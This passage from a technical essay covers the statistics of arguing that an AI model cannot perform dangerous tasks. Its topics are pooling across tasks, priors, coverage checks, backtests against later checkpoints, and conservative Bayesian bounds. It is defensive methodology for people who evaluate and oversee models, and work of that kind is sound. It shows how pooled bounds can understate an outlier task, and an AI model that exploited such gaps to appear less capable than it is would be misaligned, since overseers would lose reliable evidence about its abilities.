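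The proposed solution is to train the model until the forecast becomes accurate. In the password game, this reduced the squared forecast error about sixtyfold and also lowered the worst-case risk. On the toxic prompts, a gentler version of the training reduced the error by a factor of 3.2. Developers could use this training to make a model's failures easier to predict, but it requires a large set of prompts that already includes the dangerous kinds. An evaluator who doesn't know which tasks are the exceptions would first have to find them.

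### Grouping tasks and leaving some out of the pool

An evaluator can pool only tasks that belong together, instead of looking for one population that fits every task. Network intrusions might form one group and writing deceptive emails another. But each group then contains fewer tasks, so the evaluator learns less about how much the tasks within it vary.

Medical statisticians have tested automatic ways to decide which groups should share information. *A comparison of Bayesian information borrowing methods in basket trials* simulated trials of one drug on five types of cancer. In one scenario, the drug worked for only one type, which had just seven patients. An ordinary hierarchical model detected the effect 63.7% of the time, while the other methods, including separate analysis of each type, detected it 68.7% to 70.2% of the time. The hierarchical model also produced more false positives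 than the other methods. When the drug worked for some types but not others, the model's false-positive rate for the types where the drug didn't work reached 42%, compared with a target of 10%.

The paper proposes a stricter version of the exchangeability–nonexchangeability model, which lets each group either borrow information from the others or be analyzed separately. The stricter version first excludes from borrowing any group whose observed response rate differs too much from every other group's. At the strictest setting, a group can borrow only if its observed rate exactly matches another's. This kept false positives close to the target in the simulations. But like other rules that respond to conflicting results, it gives no protection when every attempt fails. It then excludes no tasks and, if every task had the same number of attempts, sets the probability of borrowing to 100%.

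*Robust Bayesian hierarchical models for basket trials* (Cao, Mozgunov and Zheng, 2026) extends the approach to two outcomes at once, the drug's benefits and its side effects. One of the paper's models can share information about one outcome and not the other. An evaluator could use the same structure to pool partial progress on a set of tasks without pooling complete successes, if there is reason to think the tasks have similar early steps but different final ones.

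It is safer to decide before the test to analyze the most dangerous tasks separately. Evaluators can also run pooled and separate analyses side by side, as in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*. If the two agree, the pooling assumptions have little effect on the results.

The evaluator can also give critical tasks more attempts. Some efficient testing methods, such as Pilditch's optstop, do the opposite. Optstop can stop testing an item early when its results are consistent and spend the remaining attempts on items with mixed results. This works well for estimating an average, but a dangerous task may get fewer attempts because the model keeps failing it. An evaluator with 200 attempts and ten tasks could instead give the most dangerous task 119 attempts and the other nine tasks 9 each. If all 119 attempts fail, the upper bound for that task is 2.5%, the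 same as the pooled bound but with no assumption about the other tasks.

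## Testing and reporting a bound that depends on its prior

Few evaluators can run 119 attempts at every dangerous task, so most will lower their bounds with a prior or pooling and then have to defend that choice. In the running example, a model fails all twenty attempts at each of ten tasks. A hierarchical model with two candidate populations, Beta(1, 99) and Beta(1, 9), lowers the bound on each task from 13.3% to 2.5%. An evaluator or an outside auditor can check such a bound in several ways, the easiest of which requires no test results.

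### Simulating results from the prior

A prior implies predictions about the test, and people who know the tasks can judge those predictions more easily than the parameters of a beta distribution. To generate these predictions, the evaluator draws a population from the prior, draws ten success rates from that population, and simulates twenty attempts at each task. After repeating this a few thousand times, the evaluator asks whether the simulated results look like those a real model might produce. For the priors used so far, the evaluator can also calculate the predictions exactly.

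| Prior | Chance that all 200 attempts fail | Chance that the model can do at least one task more than half the time | 95% bound on a tested task after 200 failures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform, no pooling | 1 in 17 trillion | 99.9% | 13.3% |
| Uniform, complete pooling | 0.5% | 50% | 1.5% |
| Beta(1, 99) or Beta(1, 9) | 7.9% | 1.0% | 2.5% |
| The same, plus averages of 0.1% and 0.01% | 49% | 0.5% | 0.5% |
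| Beta(1, 99) or Beta(0.1, 0.9) | 9.2% | 28% | 2.5% |

The uniform prior without pooling fails this check badly because it makes the observed result practically impossible, yet it gives the most cautious bound in the table. The check measures whether a prior is believable, and an unbelievable prior can still give a cautious bound.

The prior from the running example, Beta(1, 9), has a different fault, which is that it makes outliers too unlikely. Models often do well at one task and fail a similar one, but this prior gives only a 1% chance that the model can reliably do at least one of the ten tasks. Replacing it with the uneven population Beta(0.1, 0.9) raises that chance to 28% without changing the bound, so an evaluator who makes a claim only about tested tasks can allow for outliers without weakening the claim.

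With the two lowest populations added, the prior gives a 49% chance of seeing no successes in 200 attempts. A developer who uses this prior should be able to explain why that probability was reasonable before the test. The evaluator should run this check before seeing any results, because afterwards it is tempting to choose the prior that made the failures most likely, which favours the lowest bound in the table.

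### Counting how often the bound is right

The next check is on coverage, the share of tests in which a bound or interval contains the true value. The evaluator picks a true success rate, simulates many tests, calculates the bound for each, and counts how many of the bounds contain that rate.

Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, used simulations to test the error bars that AI researchers usually report. These error bars rely on the central limit theorem and treat an average of many results as following a bell curve. When a model fails every question, the formula gives an error bar of zero width. They drew 100 true success rates and simulated 200 tests for each rate at each of four sizes, from 3 to 100 questions. Even with 100 questions, the supposed 95% intervals contained the true rate only 92.5% of the time. Bayesian intervals with a uniform prior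 did well at every size.

Other common methods also fail when every observed value is zero. *Scoring What Matters* (2026) notes that intervals based on resampling the data, or on Student's t distribution, can then shrink to a single point. The exact frequentist interval avoids this problem. When every attempt fails, it is closely related to the bound of roughly 3/n. In the simulations of *Estimating Uncertainty in Classifier Performance with Applications to Large Language Models* (2026), its coverage was always at least 95%, while that of other methods fell as low as 60% in samples under 50.

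Bayesian intervals have done well in tests, but those tests are limited evidence that they would do well in an inability argument. In their main tests, Bowyer and colleagues drew the true rates from the same uniform prior that they used in the analysis, which guarantees that a 95% bound holds 95% of the time. They also simulated true rates from other distributions, including one centred on about 17%, and the Bayesian intervals generally still did no worse than the standard ones. But an inability argument concerns much lower rates, which Pilditch's coverage test of optstop also mostly left out.

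An evaluator should therefore fix the true rates near zero instead of drawing them from the prior. The table shows the results for the running example. Each entry is the chance, over the possible test results, that the pooled bound for one task is at least as high as that task's true rate.

| True rate on the task | Coverage if the other nine tasks have the same rate | Coverage if the other nine tasks are impossible |
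|---|---|---|
| 1% | 100% | 100% |
| 3% | 80% | 46% |
| 5% | 95% | 26% |
| 10% | 88% | 4% |

When the tasks are alike, the pooled bound covers the true rate reasonably often, though less often when that rate is around 3%, because the bound can be as low as 2.5%. When the task is an outlier, the bound is nearly always too low. If the true rate is 10%, for example, the bound exceeds it only if the model succeeds at least five times in twenty attempts. The unpooled bound with a uniform prior is never below 13.3%, so it covers the true rate in every case in the table.

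Reporting only the average coverage over the prior would hide the 4%. The auditor should choose the rates and patterns to test, starting with the lowest rate that would be dangerous on a single task.

### Backtesting on models whose abilities are now known

Simulations test a statistical model against invented data. In a backtest, the evaluator uses the proposed method to calculate a bound for the next model from only the results available at an earlier date. That model's later results show whether the bound was too low.

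In tests on Cooling Tower, an earlier checkpoint of Claude Mythos Preview failed ten times, and a newer one succeeded in three of ten attempts. Suppose an evaluator had started from a uniform prior and pooled ten failures from each of five earlier models at full weight. The bound for the newer checkpoint would have been 5.7%, with a 0.3% chance of three or more successes in ten attempts. Using only the earlier checkpoint's ten failures would have given a bound of 23.8% and a 9% chance of three or more successes. To raise that chance to even 5% with the pooled data, the evaluator would have had to count each old attempt as less than about 0.3 of a new one.

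Like the missed trend forecasts, this case is well known because it was a surprise. A fair backtest has to include every task the earlier models had failed by the chosen date, whether or not a later model solved it. It should also choose the prior and the weights by the same rules the evaluator proposes to use now.

The small number of past models also limits how much backtesting can show. Ten bounds that all held would show, with 95% confidence, only that the method fails less than 26% of the time. Lowering that figure to 5% would take 59 successful backtests. Testing many tasks on each past model adds less evidence than the number of tasks suggests, because one jump in capability can make all of that model's bounds fail at once, so a developer with ten past releases has closer to ten independent backtests than to hundreds.

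### Changing the prior and the amount of pooling

The next step is to check whether another reasonable prior would change the decision. In *A Robust Bayesian Approach to Modelling Epistemic Uncertainty in Common-Cause Failure Models*, Troffaes, Walter and Kelly (2013) give an engineering example in which four backup components can fail together. In 36 recorded failures, the four had never all failed at once. Under commonly used priors, the estimated share of failures involving all four ranged from 0.1% to 2.5%, a spread that Troffaes and his colleagues call "somewhat alarming".

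They recommend starting with a set of priors. The analyst gives a range for the prior average, m, and a range for r, the number of imagined observations behind it. If an event has not occurred in n observations, its posterior average is

rm/(n + r).

For their application, they find values of r between 1 and 10 reasonable. If an evaluator adopts that range for a model that has failed twenty attempts, and caps the prior average at 5%, the posterior average is at most 1.7%. If the evaluator can't limit the prior average at all, the posterior average could be as high as 33%. In both cases the highest estimate comes from r = 10, because the failures lower the average less when the prior contains more imagined observations.

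For a safety decision, it is most useful to know which assumption changes the answer. Suppose the developer will release the model only if the bound on every tested task is below 5%. In the running example, every pooled bound passes and every unpooled bound fails, so the decision depends on whether the tasks are similar enough to pool. If the limit were 1%, the decision would also depend on which low-rate populations the evaluator had listed.

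The evaluator can then calculate how much doubt about pooling would change the decision. Suppose the task of interest belongs to the Beta(1, 99) population with some probability, and otherwise has a separate success rate with a uniform prior. After twenty failures, the bound stays below 5% unless the evaluator started with at least a 74% probability that the task was separate. If the prior for a separate task is instead uniform between 0 and 10%, a starting probability of 31% is enough to raise the bound to 5%. A report should therefore state the prior used for a separate task along with the starting probability at which the bound reaches 5%.

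### When no single prior can be defended

Sensitivity analysis covers only the priors someone thought to try. Conservative Bayesian inference, which Zhao and Littlewood also applied to a company's earlier systems, searches all priors that agree with a few stated beliefs and gives the least favourable answer. Its inventors developed it to show that safety systems rarely fail. Here too, a system's failure corresponds to a model's success at a dangerous task.

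Suppose an assessor is willing to say only that the success rate p is at most e with probability t. The assessor wants to know how confident to be, after n failed attempts, that p is at most some larger bound b. To find the worst prior, one can move its probability around within the limits of that belief:

1. The share t must lie at or below e. Failures count least in favour of this share if the rate is as high as it can be, so all of it goes at e.
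2. The remaining share, 1 − t, may lie anywhere above e. It does the most harm above b, where it counts against the claim.
3. Among the rates above b, the ones just above b survive a run of failures best, so all of that share goes there.

Bayes' rule then gives the lowest possible posterior confidence that p ≤ b:

t(1 − e)^n / [t(1 − e)^n + (1 − t)(1 − b)^n].

With t = 50%, e = 0.1% and b = 5%, twenty failures give a confidence of at least 73%, and sixty give at least 95%, under any prior that agrees with the stated belief.

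| Prior probability that the rate is at most 0.1% | Confidence in a 5% bound after 20 failures | Failures needed for 95% confidence | 95% bound after 20 failures |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 23% | 103 | 22.7% |
| 50% | 73% | 59 | 13.8% |
| 90% | 96% | 15 | 3.8% |

An assessor who starts at even odds needs 59 failures, the same number the frequentist calculation requires. The method requires fewer attempts only if the assessor already thinks a very low rate is more likely than not. It reduces the prior to one or two numbers that others can dispute, but those numbers still need support from outside the test.

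*Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* (Zhao, Salako and colleagues, 2020) proves a more general version and applies it to self-driving cars. The standard frequentist calculation requires 275 million miles without a death to show that a car is as safe as a human driver. The requirement falls to 69 million miles with a 90% prior belief that the car is a hundred times safer than a human driver, and rises to 476 million with a 10% prior belief.

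They also point out that no amount of testing can support a bound below e, because the stated belief allows the rate to be exactly e. A single success drops the guaranteed confidence to zero, because the share t could lie at a rate of exactly zero, which one success rules out. To avoid this, the assessor has to add a belief about the lowest possible rate.

#### A new version of the system

Zhao and colleagues extend the method to a car that replaces an already tested one. Suppose the old version has driven the 69 million miles. If the assessor is certain that the new version is no worse, the new version needs no further testing. At 99% certainty, it needs 19 million miles of its own, and at 80% it needs 170 million. That is more than the old version needed, because the assessor has no direct 90% belief about the new version's safety, only a belief that it is no worse than the old one. For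 an AI model, "no worse" means no more capable at the dangerous task. A developer can seldom be even 80% certain of that for a new checkpoint.

#### A worst case for one claim only

The least favourable prior depends on the claim. For the assessor with even odds and sixty failures, the prior that is worst for the 5% bound gives the model a 14% chance of at least one success in its next hundred attempts. Another prior consistent with the same belief puts the upper share near 1.3% instead of 5%, which raises that chance to 30%. Zhao and colleagues warn that reusing a worst-case prior for a different claim always errs towards optimism. An evaluator who reports several quantities therefore has to search for the worst prior for each one.

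In *Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems*, Salako and Muhammad (2025) worked out the worst case for future failure-free operation and compared it with the result from a uniform prior. They chose three claims that each require 4,602 tests without a failure under the uniform prior. One was a 99% chance that a system will handle its next 46 demands. They then looked for the worst prior that gives three ranges of failure rates the same probabilities as the uniform prior does. With that prior, the requirement rose to between about 39,000 and 52,000 tests, depending on the claim and the ranges.

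Most of this roughly tenfold increase arises because the three ranges specify so little about the prior. With one of the cut-offs used, the uniform prior gives a 99.99% probability to failure rates above one in ten thousand and spreads it smoothly across them, while the worst case puts all of it at the single most damaging rate. Someone with real grounds for assuming that smoothness can keep the lower requirement. For anyone who chose the uniform prior only because it looked neutral, the tenfold gap measures how much that choice lowered the requirement.

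#### When attempts are not independent

All the formulas so far assume that attempts are independent. If a broken tool or a faulty scoring script makes every attempt fail, 200 failures provide no more evidence than one. Salako and Zhao (2022), in *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests*, add a second unknown to the model, the probability that one failure is followed by another, and let the assessor state how likely the tests are to be correlated. *The Unnecessity of Assuming Statistically Independent Tests in Bayesian Software Reliability Assessments*, a companion paper from 2022, does the same for an assessor who has a complete prior for the failure rate but doubts independence.

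With any doubt of this kind, a long run of failures can eventually lower confidence. Suppose the assessor with even odds assigns 5% probability to the possibility that all attempts succeed or fail together, with a chance of success just above 5%. The guaranteed confidence in the 5% bound is 70% after twenty failures and 87% after sixty. It peaks at about 90%, short of the 95% target, and falls to 79% after a thousand. A thousand independent failures would be somewhat surprising even at a success rate of 0.1%, but attempts that all succeed or fail together would easily produce them. Salako and Zhao show that the decline disappears if the assessor thinks a success rate of exactly zero is possible, but the doubt still limits how high the confidence can go.

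To guard against a shared fault, evaluators can start each attempt in a fresh environment and run the same setup on a task the model is known to be able to do. If the scoring script records those successes, a shared fault becomes much less likely, which further failures could not show, however many there were.

#### Sets of priors for a hierarchical model

Aghazadeh-Chakherlou, Guo and colleagues (2025), in *A Hierarchical Imprecise Probability Approach to Reliability Assessment of Large Language Models*, use sets of priors when pooling across tasks. In their beta-binomial model, the population's average has a Beta(a, b) hyperprior, and r, which measures how alike the tasks are, has a gamma hyperprior. The assessor gives a range for each hyperprior parameter. The software fits the model for many combinations of values from these ranges and reports the highest and lowest posterior curves,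 which they call an envelope.

The tests covered four language models and four sets of coding and reading questions. Changing a and b mostly moved the envelope up or down, while changing the gamma parameters mostly made it wider or narrower. In simulations with a true overall success rate of 58.6%, the choice of prior mattered with hundreds of questions per set, but much less with thousands.

The models answered between 42% and 91% of the questions correctly, so these experiments give little idea of how the method behaves when success rates are near zero. A simple case suggests that the prior would matter far more at those rates. In the main experiments, a and b each range from 1 to 12. If an evaluator applied those ranges to the 200 failures and treated the ten tasks as identical, the 95% bound would run from 1.4% to about 8%. The same data could therefore put the bound above or below a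 developer's 5% limit, depending on the values of a and b.

#### Are worst-case priors too implausible to use?

Nobody believes that a model's success rate is either exactly 0.1% or just above 5%, with nothing in between, so a critic can reasonably ask why such a prior should decide whether a developer releases a model. Salako and Muhammad reply that these priors "do not represent the assessor's beliefs per se". The assessor's beliefs are the stated limits, and the prior shows what those limits fail to rule out. If the resulting bound seems too pessimistic, the assessor should find out which further belief is missing and whether any evidence supports it.

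This often works with modest additions. Suppose the assessor with even odds also believes the remaining 50% is split equally between rates above and below 5%. Twenty failures then guarantee a confidence of 87% instead of 73%, and reaching 95% takes 44 failures instead of 59. The assessor has to defend one more number, which is much easier than defending a full prior distribution.

The reply is convincing if the goal is a guarantee, but less convincing if the goal is an estimate. A worst case is the right thing to report to someone who distrusts the developer's prior, but it is a poor guide to how capable the model probably is. A high estimate is also not always the cautious one, as with the false-positive rate in Casey's case. An evaluator can report both the worst case and the model's probable capability, provided that nobody mistakes the guaranteed confidence for a best guess.

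### What a report should contain

A reader should be able to redo the calculation with a different prior, so the report should include the raw counts for each task as well as the total. "No successes in 200 attempts" could come from ten tasks or 200, which would give very different bounds for a new task. The report should also record who chose the prior and when.

Readers can judge borrowed evidence more easily when the report converts it into an equivalent number of attempts. In the running example, the pooled bound equals the bound from 119 straight failures at a single task, so the other nine tasks and the prior together add as much evidence as 99 more failures at that task. A claim about new tasks would require more tasks rather than more attempts at each. To show without assumptions about the population that at most 5% of tasks have a success rate of 3% or more, the evaluator would need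 130 randomly chosen tasks with twenty failures at each.

The table fills in the list for the running example, assuming that the developer chose the prior and set a release limit of 5%.

| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| Quantity bounded | Success rate on each of the ten tested tasks, for one checkpoint with stated prompts, tools and token limit |
| Raw counts | 0 of 20 at each task, listed separately |
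| Prior and who chose it | Beta(1, 99) or Beta(1, 9) with equal odds, chosen by the developer before the test |
| Bound with pooling | 2.5% |
| Bound without pooling | 13.9% from the failures alone, 13.3% with a uniform prior |
| Attempts that would replace the borrowed evidence | 99 more failures at each task, 990 in total |
| Result that would overturn the claim | Two successes in twenty attempts at any one task, which would raise its bound to 5.2% |

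The developer should set the last entry before testing and calculate how likely it would be if the model were dangerous. If the model's true success rate on one task were 10%, it would succeed two or more times in twenty attempts only 61% of the time, so the claim would survive 39% of tests. With the 99 extra attempts at that task, the bound would rise above 5% only with six or more successes, but a model with a 10% success rate would get fewer than six only 1.7% of the time.
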